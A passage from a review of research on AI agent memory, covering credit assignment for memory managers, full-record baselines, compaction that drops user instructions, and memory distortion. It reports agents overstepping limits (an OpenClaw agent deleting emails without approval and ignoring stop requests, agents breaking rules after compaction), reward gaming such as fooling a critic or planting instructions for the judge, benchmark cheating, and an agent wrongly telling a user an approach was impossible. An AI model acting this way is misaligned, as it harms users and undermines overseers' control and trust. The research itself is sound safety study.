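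The last step is a cleaner comparison because only the deletion tests during training differ. As a control, Jia and colleagues randomly shuffled which cited entries received the top credit, and accuracy was 70.5%. The benefit therefore came from identifying the right entries, not from larger rewards. The full version also gave the reader slightly more text, but it still scored 74.9% when the reader received only four entries. The test sample was small, at five conversations, but the full version beat the others on all of them.

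Sampling how the episode might continue after a decision is a more direct way to estimate the decision's value, but a critic trained on such samples reached only 65.0%.

Most entries had no effect on the exams. On part of a conversation held out for development, 74.6% of entries never reached the reader or influenced a later edit. Such an entry's contribution must be zero, because every model would have seen the same text without it. Deleting these entries changed accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting the 7.2% that the reader cited lowered it by 12.4 points. But zero credit only means that the entry wasn't needed to answer any question in this exam.

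The credit also differs from the value of the original decision. Jia and colleagues replaced 300 writes and merges with doing nothing and reran the rest of each episode. The credit had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It overrated some early writes when later merges would have made up for their absence, and underrated others that later merges built on.

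### Gaming the critic

The critic's scores are learned estimates, so a manager could learn to write entries that score well without helping the reader. Jia and colleagues limit this in two ways. Later in training, they reward each write or merge with the lowest critic score given to it or to any later write or merge in the session, so inflating one good score adds no reward. The critic's share of the total reward also fell from 9.6% in the first third of training to 1.8% in the last third.

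The researchers tested the critic before using it. It gave high scores to only 3.2% of useless entries stuffed with keywords. Deleting the 10% of entries that it scored highest lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 2.1 for random entries and 0.8 for the lowest-scored. An earlier critic had ranked entries much as its training labels did, but the researchers rejected it because it failed this deletion test.

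The researchers also tried five ways of gaming the exam, such as copying question text into entries, telling the reader to cite an entry, and planting instructions for the judge. All five lowered accuracy, by 3.1 to 9.4 points, but longer training might produce others that work. They also prove a limit on how much reward the manager could lose by following the critic. At the final setting, the limit is 17.6 points and a whole episode is worth about 50, so the proof offers little practical protection.

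### Moving to another benchmark

The manager trained on LoCoMo scored 77.5% on LoCoMo but 58.4% on LongMemEval. A manager trained on LongMemEval scored 79.0% on it, so the test's difficulty alone does not explain the drop.

Much of the problem was the store's format. The researchers had designed it for conversations between two friends about their lives, so it had no proper place for what an assistant said. It also handled changed facts poorly. When they redesigned the format and rebuilt the memories without retraining the manager, the score rose to 71.2%. A manager trained on LoCoMo with only the outcome reward scored 52.6% with the new format. Detailed credit therefore seems to teach skills that carry over, but someone still has to design a suitable store.

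### Credit from observation

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemBuilder*, give credit more often but without deletion tests. Their memory has four types of content: a core profile, events, facts and procedures. Before training, a stronger model writes five questions for each session. The manager processes the session, another model answers the questions from the new memory, and the reward is

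$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid}] \cdot \text{accuracy} \cdot (1 - 0.8\,\ell)$$

The reward is zero if the manager's output has the wrong format. The length penalty ℓ ranges from 0 to 1. For events, facts and procedures, it compares the new text with what a stronger model stored, and it applies when the manager writes far too little or far too much. Unlike Mem-α's compactness term, it doesn't reward the manager for storing almost nothing.

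The software also identifies the type of entry that the retriever returns most often, excluding the core profile, and makes the training updates for that type four times as strong. In a smaller experiment, this raised LoCoMo accuracy from 82.8% to 84.0%.

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter manager scored 81.7% on LoCoMo after imitation learning and 84.2% after reinforcement learning. When only an eighth of the sessions had question rewards, it scored 80.9%, no better than with imitation learning alone. This supports giving rewards frequently, as MaxIM's results did for running summaries. These scores can't be compared directly with those of Hindsight Memory-PRM because the readers and judges differed.

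Retrieval counts are a coarse way to assign credit. In a human check of 100 questions, the most-retrieved type of entry contained information used in the answer 95 times. But the stronger updates apply to every entry of that type, including useless ones, even when an attempt does badly. Citations are more specific, yet Jia and colleagues found that deleting a cited entry left the answer unchanged about a third of the time.

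*AttriMem* (2026) assigns credit more finely by adding local rewards to the outcome reward, based on how much individual tokens contribute to the final answer. According to its abstract, this outperformed other reinforcement-learning methods on questions about long conversations and made training more stable. Like MemBuilder, it relies on observed use, which doesn't show whether the reader could have answered correctly without an entry. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) instead checks each memory update with a verifier.

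Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves a more basic limit on observation. If a system retrieves the same number of entries for every question, as many do, even an endless log could not show how much any entry is worth. Suppose that number is two, the reader's success rate with no memory is 0.4, and two entries add 0.3 and 0.2, for a predicted success rate of 0.9. A baseline of 0.2 with entries worth 0.4 and 0.3 predicts the same rate. Lowering the baseline by 0.2 and raising every entry's value by 0.1 leaves the prediction unchanged for every possible pair.

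If contributions add up, such a log can still be used to tell whether one entry is worth more than another, unless the retriever always returns the two together. Behnam addresses this by varying how many entries the system retrieves and sometimes including relevant ones that it has rarely used. On a shared store built from HotpotQA, this raised the share of entries with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

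### Duplicates and forgetting

Deletion tests can also miss the value of an entry that has a duplicate. Suppose two entries record Buddy's allergy. If the software deletes either one, the reader can still use the other, so neither appears necessary. In Hindsight Memory-PRM, 32% of deletions left the answer unchanged, mostly because of duplicates or near-duplicates. The entries in these cases still get a credit of 0.6, because the test can't distinguish a duplicate from an irrelevant entry.

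This matters more when space is limited. A manager that deleted every entry whose individual removal made no difference could delete both records of the allergy. Jia and colleagues avoid this by not letting the manager delete anything. Merges keep the old versions, and the third layer saves the full conversation. They acknowledge that their experiments barely test forgetting, since LoCoMo puts no pressure on storage and, by their account, contains no facts that later become false. Their manager learned to organize information so that a retriever could find it, but not to decide which facts to discard.

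## Trained memory policies compared with keeping the full record

An agent can store everything instead of choosing what to keep. It can then read the whole history in a long context window, or search it when a question arrives. Training a memory manager is worth the expense only if the manager beats these simple methods on accuracy, cost or something else the developer cares about.

The main argument for keeping the full record is that deletion can be irreversible. Sun, Chen and colleagues warn that deleting an early preference too soon may permanently impair later answers, whereas an agent with the original text can still look up the preference.

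The main argument against keeping the full record is that it keeps growing. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) describes a chat of 500 messages of 50 tokens each. The history is 25,000 tokens, but an agent that resends it with every message will have processed about 6.3 million tokens by the end, because the total grows with the square of the number of messages. Reading also takes time, as Chhikara and colleagues' response times showed. Searching the record avoids most of this reading, but the more an agent stores, the more irrelevant text its searches can return.

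Each approach has a privacy advantage. A full record contains every password, diagnosis and remark about a third person that the user typed, while a manager can leave such things out. But information is easier to delete from a full record, because deleting a message removes its contents, whereas a manager may have copied them into several entries in different words. None of the comparisons below measures privacy.

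### TrustMem's comparisons

*TRUSTMEM* compares several trained systems with both simple methods. The paper's own system, TrustMem, is a 4-billion-parameter manager trained much like Mem-α. Its training adds a score from a model that checks each edit for missing, damaged or unsupported information.

One set of tests is Mem-α's validation set, which has 463 examples of the same kinds as the training data. The other comes from MemoryAgentBench (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025, *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*), which gives the agent histories of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens in chunks. TrustMem's developers used nine of its datasets, which involve finding facts, learning to classify sentences from labeled examples, and summarizing novels. The table shows the average scores they report.

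| System | Mem-α validation set | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | 58.8 | 46.1 |
| Simple retrieval | 56.7 | 50.2 |
| AtomMem | not tested | 13.2 |
| MEM1 | 22.0 | 40.6 |
| Mem-T | not tested | 49.5 |
| MemAgent | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Mem-α | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| TrustMem | 66.3 | 65.7 |

Two of the MemoryAgentBench averages are too low. The nine individual scores average 48.0 for long context and 53.2 for simple retrieval. The Mem-α paper by Wang and colleagues has identical scores in these rows and the same errors. With the correct averages, simple retrieval ties with MemAgent and beats three of the other trained systems. TrustMem's lead over simple retrieval shrinks from 15.5 points to 12.5, which is still large.

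Wang and colleagues also reported a validation average of 64.2 for Mem-α, but its seven task scores average 61.9, the figure in the table. By that average, Mem-α leads long context by 3.1 points. More than half of the lead comes from book summaries, where Mem-α scored 18.7 and long context scored 5.2. On the other six tasks, the average lead is 1.4 points.

The trained systems also lost on some tasks. On the questions adapted from LongMemEval, simple retrieval scored 58.1, beating both TrustMem (55.0) and Mem-α. Long context beat Mem-α on three of the five classification datasets in MemoryAgentBench. Without the score for checking edits, TrustMem's validation average fell to 58.7, no better than long context.

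### Handicaps in the comparison

The "long context" system was Qwen3-32B with a window of about 32,000 tokens. The MemoryAgentBench histories averaged 207,000 tokens, so only about a sixth of the text fit. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would do with the full record. The validation set is a fairer test, because its histories averaged about 11,000 tokens and fit in the window. The retrieval system was also a basic word-matching search that returned only two chunks.

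MemAgent and MEM1 were also tested on tasks that differed from their training. MemAgent was trained with the question given before the document, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it received only a description of the task before reading and the questions afterward. MEM1 was trained to search for answers over many turns, not to absorb a long history. Both systems' scores also depend heavily on who ran the tests. On MemoryAgentBench, Wang and colleagues measured 19.8 for MemAgent and 7.1 for MEM1, while *TRUSTMEM* reports 53.1 and 40.6. These differences of more than 30 points exceed most of the gaps between systems, so the low scores are weak evidence against either design.

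Memory size also differed greatly. On MemoryAgentBench, MEM1 kept an average of about 210 tokens, MemAgent 920 and Mem-α 129,000. Mem-α stored 62% as much text as it read, and on two classification datasets its memory was longer than the original text. A memory this large is closer to a reorganized copy of the record than to a selection from it. Mem-α's lead over simple retrieval probably comes more from arranging information so that a search can find it than from selecting what to discard.

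### Training a model to search instead

*Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (Zheng, McKee and colleagues, 2025) describes SUMER, a system that stores every message word for word, with its speaker and date, and trains a model to search the record. When a question arrives, the model can search by meaning or by keyword, and each result includes the two messages before and after the match. The model keeps searching until it is ready to answer, which takes about ten turns on average.

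Zheng and colleagues trained SUMER with GRPO on one LoCoMo conversation and tested it on the other nine. The reward was the judge's verdict (1 or 0) multiplied by the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer, or −1 if the attempt never submitted an answer. Every system in the table used Qwen2.5-7B to answer.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| SUMER after training | 66.8% |
| SUMER before training | 48.6% |
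| Full conversation in the context window | 46.7% |
| Mem0 | 37.7% |
| One retrieved excerpt of 500 tokens | 35.8% |
| A-MEM | 32.0% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to when each system selects information. Compression loses information, and a memory system that compresses before the question arrives has to follow general rules, which its designers may have tuned to a particular benchmark. A system that searches the full record after the question arrives can select whatever that question requires.

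The comparison favors SUMER, however, because it was the only trained system. Before training, it scored 11 points higher than Mem0 and only two points higher than using the full conversation. Training added 18 points. Memory-R1, a trained manager built on the same model, scored 61.5% on a different selection of LoCoMo questions, so trained storage may perform nearly as well. Zheng and colleagues did not train a manager and a searcher on the same questions, which would be a fairer test. They also acknowledge that LoCoMo conversations fit in the context window, and that compression may be more useful for much longer histories.

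### Original text compared with extracted facts

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) tested the effect of the stored text alone by keeping the search, the reader and the judge the same. One store held short excerpts of the conversation, and the other held facts, decisions and events that GPT-4o-mini had extracted from it. On 699 of LoCoMo's harder questions, 43.9% of answers were correct with the excerpts and 28.0% with the extracted facts. On LongMemEval, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%. When Claude did both the extracting and the answering, the gap on LoCoMo widened, with scores of 53.9% and 33.2%.

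One analysis covered 58 questions that the system answered correctly from excerpts but not from extracted facts. In 29% of these cases, the necessary information was missing from the fact store. In another 40%, it survived only as raw context attached to an entry, because the extractor had never recorded it as a fact. Storing both excerpts and facts scored 42.5% on LoCoMo, so the harm came from replacing the text with facts rather than adding facts to it.

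Extraction did better in two situations. On LoCoMo questions that the conversation could not answer, the system correctly declined 15.0% of the time with extracted facts and 6.5% with excerpts. A fuller store gives the reader more material that looks like an answer. An also ran an artificial test with planted facts that matched the extractor's categories, in which extraction scored 81% and excerpts about 25%. Selecting information in advance can therefore work well if the system knows what kind of facts will matter. Training is supposed to teach it this, but An tested only untrained extraction.

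Answering from excerpts cost 65% more per question than answering from extracted facts, because the excerpts were longer. The cost per thousand correct answers was almost equal, at $12.50 for excerpts and $11.90 for facts.

Search may also become less reliable as the record grows more varied. In *Memory Type Varies*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that when one embedding model handles several kinds of memory, the average similarity between queries and stored texts has an upper limit. This is weak evidence that search itself is limited, because a retriever needs to rank the right text first, and low similarity to unrelated texts is harmless or even helpful. Their remedy is more persuasive. They label memories as events, personal facts or general knowledge and search only the relevant types, which removes about half of the unrelated candidates from the search without deleting any memories.

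### Reading everything with a larger model

The strongest recent result in favor of keeping the full record comes from Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026). In *Beyond the Context Window*, they gave GPT-5-mini either the complete history or 20 facts retrieved from a Mem0 store that the smaller GPT-5-nano had written.

| Test | Full history | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 82.4% | 49.0% |
| LoCoMo | 92.9% | 57.7% |
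| PersonaMem v2 | 69.8% | 62.5% |

The gap was smallest on PersonaMem v2, whose questions cover stable traits and preferences. In one LongMemEval case, Mem0 stored a user's yoga frequency as twice a week and missed a later change to three times.

How much the full history helps depends on the model reading it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scored only 48.2% on LongMemEval with the same text. But better models should also write better memories. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested neither a trained manager nor Mem0's 2026 version, which reportedly scores 94.4% on LongMemEval. GPT-5-mini is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

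Their cost model shows when a memory store pays off. For *N* questions about a history of about 100,000 tokens, the costs in dollars are roughly

$$C_{\text{full}} = 0.0265 + 0.0036\,(N-1)$$

$$C_{\text{memory}} = 0.0437 + 0.0013\,N$$

Reading the full record costs 2.65 cents the first time and less after that, because the provider discounts recently processed text by 90%. Writing the memory store costs 4.37 cents once, and each question then costs 0.13 cents. The store becomes cheaper overall at about the tenth question and is 26% cheaper after 20.

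At the LongMemEval scores above, the full history remains cheaper per correct answer until about the 37th question, provided the questions come close enough together that the provider still has the processed text and applies the discount. Someone who asks one question a week would pay the full price every time, and the store would cost less from the second question on.

### What the tests miss

Hu, Wang and McAuley divide memory into four abilities: retrieving facts, learning from examples, understanding long texts as a whole, and forgetting outdated information. They judge that LoCoMo and LongMemEval adequately test only the first. To test forgetting, they built FactConsolidation, in which a later statement contradicts an earlier one and the agent must use the later one, sometimes combining it with other facts. Neither Wang and colleagues nor TrustMem's developers included this part of MemoryAgentBench,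 so the averages above hardly measure a manager's ability to replace and delete entries.

The common conversation tests don't fill this gap. By An's count, only 72 of LongMemEval's 500 questions concern facts that changed. On these, excerpts scored 77.8% and extracted facts 69.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TrustMem's developers tested updates on another benchmark, HaluMem, where TrustMem made 46.8% of them correctly, about the same as Zep, a memory system without such training, at 47.3%. HaluMem's results don't include a full-record baseline. According to *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), newer benchmarks place more emphasis on forgetting and changing information.

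Most of the tests also leave plenty of room in memory. A manager that can keep 62% of the text rarely has to choose between two useful facts. Testing every system under the same strict memory limit would show whether training teaches a model which facts to discard. But the full record wouldn't fit within that limit, so the result would tell a developer who can keep everything little.

Finally, the test questions often resemble the training questions. The training data for Mem-α and TrustMem includes shortened versions of two of the nine MemoryAgentBench datasets. TrustMem still beats simple retrieval by an average of 11.8 points on the other seven, so this overlap doesn't explain its lead. But SUMER and Memory-R1 both trained and tested on LoCoMo, and the score of Hindsight Memory-PRM's manager dropped from 77.5% on LoCoMo to 58.4% on LongMemEval. A search over the original text can also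 transfer poorly, but the developer can improve it and rerun it on the same record, whereas a better manager can't recover what an earlier one discarded.

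## Omission: instructions and facts lost from memory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

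In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue blamed compaction. Her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's history, and in the process "it lost my original instruction". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

The explanation rests on Yue's account. TechCrunch could not verify what happened to the inbox, according to its article *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*. Reports differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions hundreds of emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the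 agent's files, and said she might have missed one. A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored her later messages telling it to stop.

### The inbox experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and Yue's instruction, nearly word for word. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it using OpenClaw's summarization prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions. The researchers generated 20 such summaries and continued from each one five times, for a total of 100 sessions.

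The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 25 sessions, the summary still contained the instruction to wait, and the agent deleted emails in two of them. It deleted emails in 28 of the other 75.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the lost instruction was a large part of the problem, but not all of it. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Yue's explanation is plausible, though the experiment can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

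### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues then ran a broader test. They wrote 15 standing instructions on how an agent should work, such as showing the user every email before sending it, and added each one to the first user message of long histories of tool use, web research and chat. A language model judged whether the instruction was still present after compaction.

On average, 17% of the instructions survived. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for COMPINT, an earlier name for this test from a version of the paper with a different title, so the two figures count as one piece of evidence.

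The average hides large differences, as these survival rates show:

| Compaction method | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

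GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% of the instructions on average, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The other methods together, including some not shown here, averaged 6%. The 17% is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent's performance.

Instructions survived more often when the history was short or when they came late in it. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of instructions from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. The early losses matter because people often state their rules at the start.

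The planted instructions had little to do with the surrounding conversation, which may have made them easy to drop. But even the best method kept only 28.6% of 126 instructions that people had written in real software issues.

### What coding agents keep and drop

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on long tasks, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on parts of three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program using only the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a test.

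The researchers compared five compaction methods:

- The agent summarizes its own history.
- The software also clears old tool results.
- The software also saves the full history to a file that the agent can open later.
- The software removes the agent's earlier reasoning before the agent writes the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

None of the other methods, including the saved history, clearly beat ordinary self-summarization. Removing the reasoning or using the smaller model lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with either method.

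Salle and colleagues also varied how soon compaction happened, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. The setting barely changed its scores or those of Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with late compaction and 0.38 with the earliest. Gemini rarely filled enough of its window to trigger compaction, so its results are not very informative.

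The summaries were much worse at preserving rules. ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth. The summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models also compacted more often and so wrote most of the later summaries, which may explain part of the increase in omitted rules between the first and tenth summaries. But losses also build up because nobody repeated the ProgramBench rules, so a summary could not recover a rule that an earlier one had left out.

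To study real use, Salle and colleagues took 44 coding sessions between people and agents from a dataset called SWE-chat. They identified 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked the next summary for each. Overall, 81% survived, but the losses depended on the type of instruction:

| Type of instruction | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
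| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

This survival rate is far higher than Wang and colleagues' 17%, but the tests were very different. Many of the SWE-chat instructions described the product itself, and the judge also counted instructions as surviving if the summary clearly implied them. Wang and colleagues planted their rules at the start of long histories and mostly used less capable models.

The type of instruction also helps explain why task scores held up. After compaction, a coding agent can reopen its files to see what it has built and often what remains to be done, but the files don't contain a rule that appeared only in the conversation. Benchmarks mostly score the finished product, so forgetting such a rule may not lower the agent's score.

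### When a missing rule leads to a violation

An agent that has lost a rule may not break it. Salle and colleagues counted rule violations between successive compactions on ProgramBench, excluding runs in which the agent had cheated before the first compaction. The agent broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of the rules that the summary had kept. There were only 26 violations in total, so this difference could easily be due to chance. In the runs where Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it usually did so before any compaction, so lost rules can't explain most of its violations.

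Results from the SWE-chat sessions were also inconclusive. Half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. The agent violated 7 of the 24 that did, compared with 26 of 137 instructions that the summary had kept.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a much stronger effect using tasks in which the agent needed the rule. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent worked on other things, the software compacted the history, and a user then asked for something the rule forbade, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen ran nine of these tasks three times each on seven models.

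No model broke the rule when it could see the full history. After the history was compacted once, the models broke the rule 30% of the time, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When they were never given the rule, they carried out the request it forbids 47% of the time.

Chen had three other models check 81 of the compacted histories. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 cases where it was missing and in none of the 18 where it had survived. In a further test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when a summary left it out, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary and changed nothing else.

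The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. On the five tasks with company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

Compaction increased violations most for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Models learn to respect general norms in training, and compaction doesn't change their weights, but it can remove a company's spending limit because that exists only in the text the agent receives.

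Chen's 30% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents break rules, because every test ended with a forbidden request and the summaries had to be very short. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chen's results show how much a missing rule can matter when it applies, while those of Salle and colleagues suggest that on some tasks a missing rule seldom applies.

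### Prompts, not rewards

Most of the summarizers in these studies were general-purpose models following a prompt. None of the experiments trained a model to summarize or rewarded it for shorter summaries. Developers may have already trained some of the models on compaction, as Cursor did with Composer, but the studies did not test the effect of that training. The results therefore don't show that any model had an incentive to omit a rule.

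Lack of space only partly explains these omissions. A 15-word summary can hardly hold both a task and its rules, but Chen's rules took up only about 47 tokens, and most real summaries have room for that. The prompt also matters. When Wang and colleagues added a request to preserve all lasting instructions, the share of these instructions that survived in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, though most were still lost.

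Salle and colleagues suggest that the model concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The agent can continue without the rules, though perhaps not correctly. This would explain why summaries favor what to build over how to build it, but the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

### Storing rules apart from the summary

If summaries tend to drop instructions, the software can store them elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list. After compaction, the software attached the list to the summary. The small model needed only a prompt, with no special training. Its lists contained between 90% and 95% of the planted instructions, depending on the type of history.

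Chen's version, called constraint pinning, copies each rule word for word into the context after every compaction. It also had little effect on permitted actions. Agents completed 99% of them with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full history.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, used a similar method for rules that the agent overlooked even though they were still in the context window. Their histories were only about 6,000 tokens long. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely 1.0% of the time when the user repeated the rule, and 12.4% of the time when the rule appeared only earlier in the conversation. Their system records what each rule says and when it applies, then adds the relevant rules to each new request.

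| Test | Without separate storage | With separate storage |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: agent chose the permitted action, tool use | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Same, chat | 53.9% | 93.4% |
| Chen: agent broke the rule after compaction | 30% | 0% |
| Shen and colleagues: Qwen3.5-4B finished the task unsafely | 31.1% | 4.3% |

Wang and colleagues' test offered two choices, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The gains are large and consistent across three designs, but each misses some rules.

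Wang and colleagues' list would miss a rule in a company document or a tool result, because the small model extracts instructions only from user messages. The model's prompt also excludes instructions that apply only to the current task. The model might have skipped Yue's request to wait for approval, because that request was about one inbox. The researchers did not test the list in their inbox experiment or on the instructions from real software issues. Among the planted instructions, the list most often missed rules about actions, which protect against unwanted emails and deletions. It missed 17% of these rules in the chats.

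The list also only grows. If a user bans deletions on Monday and allows them on Tuesday, the ban stays on the list. The software would need a way to update or remove old rules, which brings back the risk of losing one that still applies.

Pinning works only for rules that someone has stated. A user who corrects the agent's tone three times has shown a preference without stating a rule, so there is no sentence to copy.

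An agent can also break a rule it has stored, as it did in the 13 sessions with deletions in the inbox experiment. Shen and colleagues therefore added a check that repairs or blocks forbidden actions before they happen. Qwen3.5-4B finished 1.9% of tasks unsafely with both the stored rules and the check, and 2.1% with the check alone. Adding the stored rules mainly increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 77.1% to 81.2%.

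### Losing a decision

Storing rules doesn't help when compaction removes something the agent worked out for itself. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to fix a problem with text copied from a terminal. The agent found a way to do exactly what the user had asked, but compaction happened before it had built anything, so it had no files showing the approach. Afterward, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

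The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the summarizer did not receive. Even a perfect summarizer would have had to infer the decision from the agent's messages and actions.

Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three methods. Their own method trims the record instead of summarizing it. It keeps all messages between the user and the agent, shortens the tool calls, and removes tool results and reasoning. They tell the agent what is missing and let it search the full record, including its old reasoning. The agent stuck to its original plan about twice as often with this method as with the standard summary or a rival method. Without compaction, it did so in all 15 runs.

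The method still beat both alternatives when the agent could not search its old reasoning, apparently because its messages and actions held enough clues to the plan. These results come from a single session, but a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, also kept to the plan more often with this method.

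## Distortion: stored information altered or invented

A false entry in memory can do more damage than a missing one, because the agent reading it has no sign that it is wrong. Entries become false in several ways.

In corruption, the agent changes a true fact. *TRUSTMEM* gives an example from MEM1, which read that Voltaire was a leading writer in 18th-century Paris but stored him as a 17th-century writer.

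An agent can invent a memory that has no basis in what it read. MemAgent read a list of sample commands for a classification exercise, including "add new email to contacts". It recorded that the user had added an email on January 10, 2024, and that the user had a friend named John.

In overgeneralization, a useful lesson loses the conditions under which it applies. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does chores in a simulated home. Only 8 of the 48 test tasks required looking at an object under a desk lamp, but after 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 entries in the agent's memory began with an instruction to always light objects with the lamp.

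### Why false entries are hard to catch

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. For questions the assistant had answered correctly, they either removed the necessary fact from memory or replaced it with a plausible false one. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same entries without changing any facts.

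| Planted error | Error still in memory at the end | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with the control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact removed | 65% | 28% | 3% |
| Fact replaced | 80% | 45% | 2% |

When a false fact led to a wrong answer, the assistant quoted the altered entry as evidence 97% of the time. The false fact raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other entry in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when one did. Duplicate entries therefore give some protection against distortion, though a reward for compactness discourages them.

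The assistant also checked its answers against its own memory, without knowing whether the answers were right. In two thirds of the cases where the memory contained a false fact, it found nothing wrong, because the answer matched the false entry.

### Where the errors arise

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests extraction, updating and answering separately. Twenty simulated users talk with an assistant over many sessions. After each session, GPT-4o compares the memory of the system being tested with a list of facts the system should have stored or updated, and grades the system's answers to questions. The assistant also makes false claims about the user, which the user never confirms and the system should ignore.

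| System | Expected facts stored | Stored entries that were accurate | False claims stored | Updates made correctly | Updates made wrongly | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 0.4% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 0.5% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 1.2% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 35.3% |

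Much of the distortion starts at extraction. In one example, a user who had disliked parrots became fascinated by them, but the system recorded the dislike. In another, the user's supportive friends were Linda and Joseph, but the assistant called them Linda and Mark, and the system stored Mark. Mem0's 2026 version also stores what the assistant says, so it could let in more errors of this kind. MemOS stored the most true facts but also the most false claims.

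The low rate of wrong updates is misleading because the systems made few updates. A system that never stored a user's old job has nothing to correct when the user changes jobs, so the test counts the update as missed rather than wrong. About one in ten of the updates Memobase made were wrong.

Errors in memory cause only some of an assistant's wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues traced 394 of their assistant's wrong answers to the earliest faulty stage by replacing each stage's output with a correct version. They attributed 18% to writing, 10% to updating, 34% to retrieval and 38% to answering. These figures include omissions as well as distortions.

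### Lessons that get worse with each rewrite

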